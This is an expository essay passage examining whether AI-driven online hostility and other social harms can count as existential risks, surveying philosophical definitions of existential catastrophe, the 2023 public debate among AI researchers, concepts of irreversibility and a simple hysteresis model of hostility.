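# Whether AI-driven social harms such as online hostility count as existential risks

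## Existential risk, social harm and the question between them

Existential risk research studies outcomes that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a major topic in the field, mainly because some researchers fear that people will build machines more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. AI also contributes to slower, more familiar problems, such as abuse on social media, distrust between political camps and faked material in public debate. These are social harms, which damage relations, trust, shared knowledge or institutions rather than directly causing physical destruction. Researchers disagree about whether a social harm could ever be severe and permanent enough to belong in the study of existential risk. Online hostility is a good test case because it is plainly harmful but looks nothing like the disasters the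 field usually discusses.

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another outcome that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The simplest example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. The part of the definition about potential is harder to apply, because it covers worlds in which people survive but can never recover, and writers differ over how bad and how lasting such a condition must be. Some definitions cover only extinction. U.S. federal law, for example, has since December 2022 limited "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Under that definition, online hostility would count as an existential risk only if it could lead to human extinction.

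Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. It means a risk of serious damage to human well-being worldwide, from which recovery may be possible. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed tens of millions of people across the world, but the world's population continued to grow afterwards. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) includes social collapse and totalitarianism in this category, alongside nuclear war and biological weapons. Collapse and totalitarianism are conditions of a whole society, though. Insults and distrust may come before them, but can also be widespread without leading to either.

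### Online hostility and AI's part in it

Online hostility means insults, threats, hate speech and harassment on digital platforms, whether written by people or machines. Hate speech here means abuse aimed at people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion or an ethnic group. Online hostility is easily confused with false information, which can be polite, and with affective polarisation, which is the dislike and distrust people feel towards others because they belong to the opposing political side. Hostility is behaviour rather than an attitude, so it can change without a change in affective polarisation, and vice versa. People may despise their opponents without saying so, and a small number of very active users may post a lot of abuse on a platform while most of its members feel no particular hatred.

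AI can affect online hostility in four ways:

- Ranking of posts. Platforms use recommender systems, software that chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. The choice can carry a hostile post to millions of people or leave it almost unread.
- Machine-written content. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can write insults and threats quickly, in many languages, and with a particular victim in mind. Related programs make images, including fake sexual images of real people.
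- Automated accounts. Software can run profiles that post, reply and follow as a person would. One operator with many such accounts can look like a crowd.
- Moderation. Platforms also use AI to find hostile posts and then delete them, hide them or pass them to a human reviewer. This can reduce hostility.

AI can reduce online hostility as well as increase it, although the phrase "AI-driven hostility" suggests only an increase. AI moderation reduces hostility, and ranking can do either, depending on what the platform's engineers set it to favour. The net effect is therefore an empirical question.

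### Systemic failure

A systemic failure occurs when several interdependent institutions stop working together and the system they form no longer does its job. In a power cut that lasts for weeks, for example, fuel pumps stop, so lorries cannot deliver food; card payments fail, so shops cannot sell what they have; and hospitals run out of generator fuel. The shops, banks and hospitals may each still have their staff and buildings, but people go hungry because each institution needs the others. Congress listed "systemic failure" in the U.S. Code among the possible results of global catastrophic and existential threats, but did not define it there.

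Researchers apply the same idea to the world as a whole. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a global system made up of smaller ones and focuses on the economic, political and military ones. Problems in one can spread to another, as when job losses feed political unrest. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues, in a report on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, point out that a local shock can set off a cascade of much larger effects, and that slow stresses can weaken the global system's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb a shock and repair the damage. Both descriptions explain how a small disturbance could become a large one, but they do not establish that any particular disturbance, hostility included, is likely to do so.

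Hostility within one society differs from a failure of the global system in kind and in scale. A system fails when food, money, law and medicine stop reaching the people who need them, and a country can be full of bitter quarrels while its courts, hospitals and tax collection still work. Even if a country's institutions do fail, its neighbours can send food, lend money, take in refugees and later help to rebuild, which is a large part of why national disasters usually end. That outside help would be missing if every country failed at once.

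Online hostility is already global, because the large platforms operate in many countries at once. But a hundred societies could each become more quarrelsome without the system that connects them failing. Hostility could cause that failure only if it damaged something the connections depend on, such as trade, finance, or restraint between nuclear-armed governments. Anyone who argues that online hostility could end civilisation has to explain how it would do this damage.

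### How the two sets of concerns came apart

Researchers usually divide AI's dangers into existential risks and social or ethical risks. According to Kasirzadeh, they distinguish the two by scope, meaning how much of the world an outcome affects, and by severity, meaning whether people can recover from it. Hate speech is classed as a social risk, along with discrimination, manipulation, misinformation, surveillance and job losses. Kasirzadeh finds the division useful in practice but complains that few people have studied how the two kinds of risk are related.

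Kasirzadeh suggests two possible reasons for the gap. Researchers on existential risk have mostly considered agents, systems that act on their surroundings to pursue a goal, while researchers on ethical risk have studied a broader range of software. The two groups also tend to hold different philosophies. Several prominent writers on existential risk are associated with longtermism, the view that the very long-term future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Many who study present harms find that view objectionable or irrelevant.

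The disagreement became public in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter focused on powerful future AI. Three days later, four researchers who had written a well-known paper on the harms of language models replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the letter left out harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media that "endangers our information ecosystem", and the concentration of power among a few people. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for what those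 systems produce.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, had just left Google to speak freely about the technology. In an interview broadcast on 2 May, CNN's Jake Tapper asked whether Hinton wished he had done more to support earlier whistleblowers at the company (CNN, 2023). Tapper named Timnit Gebru, the first of the four who had answered the letter and a former Google researcher who he said was "forced out". Hinton replied that "they were rather different concerns from mine", and that they "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

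Margaret Mitchell, another of the four and a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, gave a reply of sorts the next day in an Associated Press report, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023). She said discrimination, "the propagation of hate language", toxicity and non-consensual pornography were already hurting people, and said of Hinton, "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off."

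Hinton's remark has since become a standard illustration of the divide, including in Kasirzadeh's work. Hinton compared two dangers by how serious each would be in itself, and ranked a machine takeover higher. He did not say that Gebru's concerns were unimportant, and he did not discuss whether the harms that worried her could help bring about a larger disaster. Mitchell's complaint was about priority and about who gets hurt now, and she did not claim that hate speech could end civilisation. So the best-known exchange on the subject barely addresses how hostility relates to existential risk.

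Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, did not take a side. He signed the March letter and told O'Brien that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious. His main concern at the time was that people would use chatbots to destabilise democracies, mount cyber attacks and spread disinformation, which is a worry about institutions more than about a machine takeover. Press coverage still focused on extinction. On 30 May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, more than 350 researchers, executives and others, including Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention hostility.

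The two camps have remained divided. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found a fragmented literature in which few writers considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how societies embed AI now. They clearly sympathize with the critics of existential-risk research, and because they searched only for papers about existential or catastrophic risk, their review describes that research much better than it describes the critics' work. But it supports Kasirzadeh's complaint that the ground between the two camps has received little attention.

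### Three claims

Someone who calls online hostility an existential risk may mean several things, partly because the word "risk" is ambiguous. Kasirzadeh separates four uses of it: an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, the probability of the event, and that probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A speaker can switch between these uses within a sentence, but the claims they produce about hostility need quite different evidence.

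One claim is that a hostile world would itself be an existential catastrophe, even without war, plague or collapse, because humanity would have permanently lost most of what it could have achieved. A defender of this claim need not point to any deaths, but does have to show that the loss would be worldwide, enormous and permanent. Evidence that harassment ruins lives or drives people out of politics is serious evidence of harm, but it does not show a loss of that scale or permanence.

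A different claim is that hostility is an early cause in a chain that leads to an existential catastrophe. Threats might drive capable people out of public office, losing parties might stop accepting elections, governments might stop cooperating, and a systemic failure might follow from which nobody recovers. Each link needs its own support, and a long chain is less likely than it sounds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are five steps and each has an even chance of following once the one before it has occurred. The whole chain then has a probability of about 3 per cent. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is a more developed claim of this type. It holds that many smaller disruptions, with social harms of several kinds acting together, wear down resilience until a trigger causes collapse.

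The third claim is that hostility raises the chance of an existential catastrophe that has some other source. If an engineered virus were spreading, for example, people who loathe their government might ignore its warnings, and rival parties might block measures that would have contained the outbreak. Researchers call such a condition an existential risk factor. Supporting the claim requires comparing the probability of catastrophe with and without the hostility. The size of the difference matters a good deal, since almost anything that makes a society work worse might raise the probability slightly. Even a slight rise may be important. If hostility increased the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss in a world of eight billion people would be eight million lives. That tenth of a point is also an invented figure, and the real one is hard to estimate.

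If hostility can set off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe, it normally raises the overall chance of catastrophe too. But hostility could raise that chance without being able to set off such a chain. For example, a society's quarrels might weaken its response to a virus without being able to bring down civilisation by themselves. Neither claim, if true, would make hostility a catastrophe in its own right.

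Each claim can also be made about AI specifically, but that requires additional evidence of how AI affects the level of hostility. People insulted and threatened one another long before recommender systems existed, and online abuse is older than language models. AI's contribution is the difference between current hostility, with automated ranking, writing, accounts and moderation, and the hostility there would be without them. Proof that hostility is extremely dangerous would not show how large that difference is.

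## Whether a slow decline can be an existential catastrophe

Online hostility builds up over years, and any damage it does to a society is likely to be slow too. The claim that a hostile world would itself be an existential catastrophe therefore requires a definition that includes slow changes. Most of the definitions philosophers have proposed since 2002 do include them, but their requirements for how large the loss must be and how long it must last are much stricter.

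### Bostrom's slow catastrophes

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. He called a risk endurable if people could recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and terminal if it would kill them or permanently cripple their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counted a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable, and even a worldwide dark age if it eventually ended.

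He named four kinds of existential disaster. A bang is a sudden extinction, but the other three do not have to be sudden. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a civilisation that has used technology to go far beyond present human abilities. In a shriek, they get that far but achieve only a narrow part of what would have been worth having. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation drifts "gradually but irrevocably" towards a state in which the things people value have almost disappeared.

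Bostrom reserved the word "whimper" for civilisations far more advanced than today's, and one of his two examples is a drawn-out conquest by aliens. A present-day society's slow decline through hatred fits better under "crunches", which include any stable social arrangement that permanently stops technological progress. Bostrom pointed out that many regions struggle to build institutions that support growth, and that progress has halted or reversed in many places for long periods. A world too quarrelsome to keep good institutions running might be a crunch if it stayed that way for ever. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

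Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced the four kinds with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Civilisation may level off, collapse and never recover, or repeatedly collapse and rebuild. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can fix. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in good shape but later loses its prospects. One version of flawed realisation resembles political polarisation, though it too concerns a much more advanced civilisation. In that version, humanity is already fractured when it reaches maturity, splits into competing factions and may never reunite.

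To be an existential catastrophe, a social decline today would have to count as permanent stagnation, which is a demanding standard. Bostrom thought people would probably rebuild even if a nuclear war had destroyed global civilisation, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why people would not recover. A plateau becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last, because something is likely to improve or worsen humanity's condition eventually. Bostrom also described a delay of several million years in putting the universe's resources to good use as "brief". By that standard, a thousand years of bitter politics followed by a recovery would be a negligible delay.

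### Ord's decisive moment

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, as would an irreversible worldwide collapse or "failed world". Ord excluded "new dark ages", though they would be terrible, because people could emerge from them. According to passages quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, he left the exact threshold vague but required that very little potential remain. A catastrophe can still be existential if there is a remote chance of recovery.

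Ord also wrote, in a line that Kasirzadeh quotes, that he understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and not as a combination of events that is bad in sum. That seems to exclude a slow decline, but he dates a climate catastrophe to the time when people's actions make the worst effects of warming all but inevitable, even if those effects might not arrive for centuries. His estimates of risk for the next hundred years include any disaster whose point of no return falls within that period. The decisive event also need not cause immediate suffering. He compares a civilisation that permanently gives up further progress to parents who choose not to educate their child, a choice that causes no suffering on the day but may ruin the child's prospects.

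For Ord, the catastrophe occurs when the outcome becomes settled, even if the damage follows slowly. Suppose distrust grew for fifty years, and in the thirtieth it passed a level from which no society could recover. Ord's approach would place the catastrophe in year thirty, even if nobody noticed anything unusual that year. It is less clear how he would classify a decline with no such point, in which each year made recovery only a little less likely.

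### From potential to expected value

Five years before his book appeared, Ord co-wrote a definition that allows for partial losses of potential. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people should try to prevent it for the same reasons they should try to prevent others. But if humanity does escape, the loss of potential was not permanent. They traced the problem to treating potential as all or nothing.

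They proposed instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of a future worth 100 units or one worth nothing has an expected value of 50. On this definition, the regime's takeover is one catastrophe, and if the remaining hope of escape later disappears, that is another. A successful escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", a very large gain in expected value. It would offset the earlier loss, though the catastrophe would still have happened.

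In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter pointed out that learning of an approaching comet would sharply lower people's estimate of the future. Under the paper's definition, the discovery would then seem to count as the catastrophe, even though it might save everyone. One of the two philosophers replied that they had specified objective probabilities to avoid this result, since those don't change when someone learns something. Similarly, a gloomy report on democracy may make its readers far more pessimistic without making democracy any worse.

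The narrowest definition that Hilary Greaves examines in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) is the premature extinction of humanity, its descendants and any other intelligent, sentient successors from Earth. A slow social decline would then qualify only if it ended in extinction. Greaves considers this too narrow because it omits permanent dictatorship and a world reduced forever to subsistence. She instead counts anything about as bad as extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. This definition works only for people who think extinction would be enormously bad, and she acknowledges that some philosophers do not.

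Another option is to define an existential catastrophe by the value that humanity actually loses. A slow decline could then qualify, although we could only tell in hindsight. But trivial acts can also have vast consequences that nobody could foresee. Helping a stranger across the road might alter which people are later born, and one of them might found a permanent dictatorship. This definition would then count the help as a catastrophe, which would be odd. One could avoid this by counting only the harm contained in the event itself, but Greaves points out that even the standard examples would then not qualify. Most of the loss from extinction or a permanent dictatorship is spread over the whole future that follows.

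Definitions based on potential have a different problem. If potential means the best future still possible, almost nothing reduces it, because some tiny chance of a full recovery always remains. Hostility could not reduce it, since people could in principle always stop hating one another. Potential might instead mean the value to be expected if humanity acted as well as it could. Hostility would not reduce that either, because a humanity acting as well as it could would make peace. Greaves rejects both readings for similar reasons and concludes that the most sensible meaning of "potential" is expected value.

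Greaves prefers to use the probabilities that the available evidence supports, and to compare how things would go if the event happened with how they would be expected to go otherwise. But she also sets out a version (4.4 in her paper) that uses objective chances and compares two dates. This version suits a slow decline better because one can apply it without first naming an event. Its chances are based on an ordinary large-scale description of the world, like the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". These chances can be bad before anyone knows it, as with a dictatorship whose permanence is still a secret.

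In words, an existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time t₁ and a later time t₂ if expected value falls by more than a large fraction, α, of the value that humanity's future had at t₁. In symbols:

E(V, p₁) − E(V, p₂) > α × [E(V, p₁) − E(V, p₁ˣ)]

Here V is value, p₁ and p₂ are the chances at t₁ and t₂, and E(V, p) is the expected value under a given set of chances. The left-hand side is the fall in expected value. The bracket is the value of humanity's future at t₁, which is the expected value at that time minus what it would be if humanity immediately but painlessly went extinct. The superscript X marks the extinction case. (The printed formula has t₂ in the extinction term, but the accompanying definition shows that t₁ is meant.) Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

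### A decline of 2 per cent a year

The formula can count a slow decline as an existential catastrophe. In a hypothetical example, extinction has a value of zero, and the expected value of the future is 100 units in 2030 and falls by 2 per cent every year. With α at 50 per cent, a catastrophe requires a fall of more than half between the two dates being compared. Expected value is 50.3 units after 34 years and 49.3 after 35, so an existential catastrophe occurs between 2030 and 2065, although no single year's decline qualifies. With α at 90 per cent, it takes 114 years.

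Whether a decline counts as a catastrophe depends heavily on the dates chosen. Someone who reviewed each decade separately would find a loss of about 18 per cent every time and never record a catastrophe. Someone who looked at 35-year periods would find one between 2030 and 2065 and another between 2031 and 2066, although both are the same decline. Slowness alone does not exclude a harm under this definition, because a slower decline only needs a longer interval. At half a per cent a year, expected value takes 139 years to fall by more than half.

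However, the example requires persistent bad luck. Expected value already accounts for what is likely to happen, so it would drop as soon as a future decline became certain. For it to keep falling by 2 per cent a year, events that could have gone either way have to keep going badly. One year a parliament might narrowly reject an electoral reform, and the next year two governments might abandon a treaty they had almost signed. A society that passes a point of no return, Ord's decisive moment, and then takes 35 years to fall apart has suffered a sudden loss of expected value, even if the decay looks gradual to the people living through it. If the society instead wastes one chance of recovery after another, expected value also falls slowly.

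A fall in expected value is also different from life getting worse for a while. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws history as a curve whose height, v(t), is the value that humanity achieves at each moment t. The value of the future is the area under the curve from now until humanity's end at time τ:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt

If we graph the value of a society over time, its total value is the area under the curve, which equals the average height multiplied by the duration. The loss from a harm is the area between the old curve and the new one, whether the gap opens in a day or over a century. A hostile society might lower the curve, end it early, or both. The philosopher William MacAskill complains in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that the term "existential risk" blurs these two kinds of loss.

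Ord's curve shows why temporary harm counts for so little. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, with each year equally valuable. If hostility made the next 35 years worthless and everything then returned to normal, the loss would be 0.0035 per cent of the future's value. If hostility instead lowered the value of every year by 1 per cent, the loss would be 1 per cent, equivalent to losing ten thousand years. That is almost 300 times worse, but still far less than half of the future's value. Convergence Analysis calls lasting but limited losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that the label does not make them unimportant.

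In these figures, a year in the distant future counts as much as the present one. Ord defends this by arguing that people deserve equal treatment whenever they live. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, which some economists might use, the next 69 years would contain about half of all the value of a steady future. A temporary disaster could then be large enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Few writers on existential risk would accept that discount rate, but the low weight they give to temporary social harm depends on rejecting it.

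The 4.4 definition does not separately require the loss to be permanent. Greaves considers adding that requirement to definitions of this kind because of an imaginary case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss, though brief, might be as large as that from extinction. She includes permanence in her own preferred definition because the realistic cases all involve lasting losses. The requirement makes little practical difference for hostility, because a passing period of hostility could hardly cause a loss large enough to meet the definition anyway.

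### Whether a catastrophe has to be an event

Under the formula, a 35-year period in which nothing dramatic happened can count as a catastrophe, which some people will see as a reason to distrust it. Most definitions still call a catastrophe an event. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, calls it an event and says that a collapse must be both global and irreversible to count.

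There is a decent case for requiring an existential catastrophe to be an event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that people think more naturally about things that happen than about things that fail to happen. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it would be strange to call that a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Greaves makes a similar distinction, which she calls natural but not obligatory. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not, even if the loss of value is huge. In the case of hostility, this requirement would exclude a world that merely failed to become kinder than it is today, but not something identifiable that made a kinder world far less likely.

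An event also gives people something to blame and prevent. Over a long enough interval, the formula adds together the losses from a drought, a botched election, a trade war and a new kind of weapon, even if they are unrelated. If expected value fell by 60 per cent over 35 years and hostility accounted for three of those 60 points, an existential catastrophe would have occurred, but it would be misleading to call hostility the catastrophe.

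Convergence Analysis replies that a catastrophe can be slow, or can pass without anyone recognising it. The post cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a world that goes wrong through its use of AI without "any discrete point" at which people agree that it has. It would be strange not to call this an existential catastrophe only because it was gradual. People in that world would have lost as much as people whose future disappeared suddenly, and they would have had the same reasons to prevent it. Ordinary usage also allows for long events, since people think of a pandemic as one event even when it lasts for years.

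The reply succeeds against the idea that a catastrophe must be quick, but it does not solve the problem of blame. That requires comparing the decline with what would have happened without the suspected cause. Greaves's preferred definition includes a comparison of this kind. Someone could treat a sustained rise in hostility as one long event and ask how much lower expected value would be with it than without it. This stretches the word "event" only a little, since wars and famines are long events too. But a vague description such as "the decline of public life" would make the comparison impossible, because nobody could say what the world would be like without it.

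### How much hostility would have to destroy

If the threshold α is 50 per cent, hostility would have to remove more than half of the expected value of humanity's future to meet it, or more than nine-tenths if α is 90 per cent. Losing half is as bad, on this scale, as exposing everyone to an even chance of immediate extinction. Raising the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would remove only about 0.1 per cent of expected value, roughly one five-hundredth of the lower threshold.

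Nobody can measure the expected value of humanity's future, and estimates depend on what one hopes the future will contain. Another commenter in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report was unsure whether an event that ruled out an unlikely but immensely valuable future should be called a catastrophe. Such an event might eliminate most of the expected value without leaving anyone worse off today. Someone else replied that this was exactly what Bostrom had in mind. Humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, but that chance may account for much of the expected value.

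Whether hostility counts as an existential catastrophe could depend on this disagreement. Suppose 95 per cent of expected value came from futures in which people settle other planets, and hostility between states made settlement permanently impossible. The loss would pass even the higher threshold, although billions of people might go on living fairly comfortable lives on Earth. Someone who cared mainly about how well those lives went would see a much smaller loss, or none. Ord says it is unclear how much the sheer size of a future civilisation adds to its value. Anyone who argues that hostility is an existential catastrophe because it would keep humanity on one planet therefore needs to defend placing so much value on settlement, as well as provide evidence about hostility.

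For a world that stays on Earth, the result depends on how bad a hostile society would be and how likely it was to recover. If permanent hostility left people with 60 per cent of the value their future would otherwise have had, the loss would be too small to count as an existential catastrophe at either threshold, even if recovery were impossible. If it left them with only 40 per cent, a one-in-ten chance of full recovery would bring the expected value of their future to 46 per cent of what it had been, a large enough loss to meet the lower threshold. A one-in-five chance would bring it to 52 per cent, and the loss would no longer meet that threshold.

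## What would make social damage irreversible

The chance of recovery can decide whether a hostile society counts as an existential catastrophe, so a claim that damage is irreversible has to be precise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forward. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. One can also argue that nothing is irreversible, since with unlimited time, energy and money people could undo the effects of almost any change. Neither sense separates existential catastrophes from lesser harms, because the first includes the damage from a single insult and the second excludes even the collapse of civilisation.

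Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" without agreeing on what it means. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 papers in which one or both ideas played a substantial part, and found that about three-quarters gave no definition. Of another 319 papers that used the words only in passing, more than a third contained a warning, which suggests that scientists often use "irreversible" mainly to convey alarm.

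The philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word in *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), and asks whether each only describes a change or also judges it. People who call a social change irreversible usually also mean that it is bad. They don't warn of the irreversible effects of learning to read, for example, even though it is very hard to undo.

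### For whom, and within what time

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has defined "irreversible" in two ways, both of which Buhr and colleagues quote. Its fifth assessment called a change irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. Its sixth compares the recovery time with the timescale of interest instead. Hostility that built up over ten years and took forty to fade would be irreversible under the earlier definition. Under the later one, it would be irreversible for a government concerned with the next election but reversible for a historian studying several centuries.

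Both definitions count only recovery through natural processes. That makes sense for an ice sheet, but societies recover partly because people work to repair them, such as by passing new laws or negotiating peace. A definition of irreversible social damage has to account for what people could do to repair it.

*Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) defines a change as irreversible for a particular party if it meets three conditions. First, its effects can be expected to last for the party's lifetime or longer. Second, the party cannot undo them and cannot acquire the means to do so. Third, the change destroys something the party has reason to think irreplaceable, or creates something that has no equivalent. The party can be anyone from one person to the whole of humanity. For example, when Tanzania's government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years, the change was irreversible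 for the farmers who had worked that land, though perhaps not for the country.

Pols and Romijn call a change locally irreversible if some group cannot reverse it but humanity as a whole could. A law against homosexuality may be irreversible for the people it targets, although a later government could repeal it. A change is universally irreversible if not even humanity as a whole could reverse it, as when a language dies with its last speaker. Most of the damage from hostility is local. Threats that drive a reporter out of her job may irreversibly damage her career, and her town if it had no other reporter, but a country can train more reporters.

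For the purposes of existential risk, social damage is irreversible if humanity as a whole is very unlikely ever to undo it, using any means it has or could acquire. "Very unlikely" is enough because definitions based on expected value allow for some hope of recovery. An existential catastrophe must be irreversible in this sense, but it must also do far more damage than the permanent loss of a language, which leaves almost all of humanity's prospects intact.

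### Five meanings of "irreversible"

People who call social damage irreversible may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The most familiar kind of irreversible damage is a loss that nobody can undo for its victims. If online abuse drives a teenager to suicide, nothing will bring the teenager back. Sunstein argues that some losses are also irreversible because what people lose is unique, so money cannot replace it even when it compensates them. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he adds that outsiders may never know whether an attempted remedy was enough. These losses are strong moral reasons to prevent abuse, but a society can suffer thousands of them and still recover. They amount to an existential catastrophe only in extreme cases, such as extinction, where nobody remains to recover.

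Damage may also be too expensive to undo. In Sunstein's account, there may be no sharp line between reversible and irreversible damage, because some damage is simply more expensive to undo than other damage. Economists use "irreversible" in a related way for sunk costs, such as spending on an advertising campaign, which an investor cannot get back. A government may easily afford repairs that a village cannot, and repairs that are too expensive today may be affordable in a century. Cost therefore makes damage existentially irreversible only if humanity will probably never be able and willing to pay to undo it.

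A system shows hysteresis when it stays in a new state after the cause of the change has gone. Two families, for example, may go on feuding long after everyone has forgotten the original quarrel. But the feud may still fade, or a mediator may end it, so persistence alone does not make a change permanent.

Lock-in is different because something actively prevents recovery. If a warlord profits from the feud and murders anyone who tries to make peace, the families' feelings are no longer the main obstacle. Lock-in can block remedies that would otherwise have worked, but only while whoever or whatever maintains it has the power to do so, and most warlords eventually lose that power.

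Finally, people can lose the ability to repair damage. Pols and Romijn observe that irreversible harms often leave a community less able to recover from the next one, which makes further losses more likely. If threats drove away a country's experienced judges, election officials and journalists, a later dispute might do lasting damage even if it were no worse than earlier ones, because the people who could have settled it would be gone. Other countries could help restore this ability, unless they had lost it too.

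Existential risk analysis does not require all five, and none is sufficient on its own. Individual losses and high costs are weak evidence of how long the damage to a society will last. Hysteresis, lock-in and lost repair capacity could make it last. To show that hostility had done existentially irreversible damage, someone would have to show that at least one of these three, or something similar, was operating worldwide and would probably prevent recovery for as long as humanity exists.

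### Hysteresis in one equation

A simple model shows how a change can outlast its cause. Let x be the level of hostility in a society and p the pressure towards it, from whatever source. Both are measured from an arbitrary midpoint, so a negative x means a fairly peaceful society and a negative p means pressure towards peace. Hostility changes over time according to

dx/dt = p + x − x³

The left-hand side is how fast hostility is rising. The x on the right makes both states self-reinforcing, since people answer insults with insults and courtesy with courtesy. The −x³ term stops hostility from rising or falling without limit.

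Hostility stops changing when dx/dt is zero, which happens when p = x³ − x. When p lies between −2/(3√3) and 2/(3√3), or about −0.385 and 0.385, three values of x satisfy this equation. The lowest and highest are stable, so hostility returns to them after a small disturbance. The middle value is a tipping point, where any small disturbance moves hostility toward one of the stable states. If p rises above 0.385, the low stable state disappears and hostility jumps to the high one. It comes back down only if p falls below −0.385, where the high state disappears.

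The table follows a society that starts out peaceful. At each step the pressure changes and hostility then has time to settle.

| Step | Pressure, p | Hostility, x |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful start | 0 | −1.00 |
| Pressure rises | 0.3 | −0.79 |
| Pressure passes the threshold | 0.4 | 1.16 |
| Pressure ends | 0 | 1.00 |
| Weak counter-pressure | −0.2 | 0.88 |
| Strong counter-pressure | −0.5 | −1.19 |
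| Counter-pressure ends | 0 | −1.00 |

With the pressure back at zero, hostility is at 1.00 instead of −1.00, so removing the cause has not restored the old state. Whether the change is reversible depends on how much counter-pressure the society can produce. If it can produce −0.5, it can return to peace and stay there after the effort ends. If it can manage only −0.2, hostility falls slightly and returns to 1.00 as soon as the effort stops, so the change is irreversible for that society.

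Counter-pressure also has to last long enough. Starting from x = 1, a counter-pressure of −0.5 takes about 5 units of time to bring hostility below zero, after which it keeps falling without further pressure. A counter-pressure of −0.4, which is just past the threshold, takes about 17. If a government applied −0.4 and stopped after 10 units, hostility would climb back to where it started, and the government might wrongly conclude that the policy could never have worked.

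Some scientists would call the jump irreversible in both societies. Buhr and colleagues quote a definition by the climate scientist Tim Lenton under which a change is irreversible if the system does not recover when the pressure drops back below the tipping point, even if a larger reduction would reverse the change. Other researchers they quote use "permanently irreversible" for a change that can never be undone. Only the permanent kind matters for existential risk, so polarisation described as "irreversible" may be much less serious than that.

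The model illustrates hysteresis but proves nothing about real societies. The figure 0.385 comes from the equation alone, and only observation can establish whether hostility responds to pressure smoothly (an I-shaped curve) or suddenly (an S-shaped one). If we replaced x − x³ with −x, hostility would follow the pressure up and down, with no jump and no hysteresis. Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative hypothesis also relies on critical thresholds, leaves it to others to set them.

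### Two models of polarisation

Researchers have found hysteresis in more detailed models too. In 2021 the sociologist Michael Macy and colleagues published a computer simulation of a divided political group. *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization* (2021), a news release from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, compares the group to the U.S. Senate. The researchers varied how much members tolerated disagreement and how strongly they identified with their party relative to their views on issues. They also introduced outside shocks, such as a war or a pandemic, that gave everyone a common interest.

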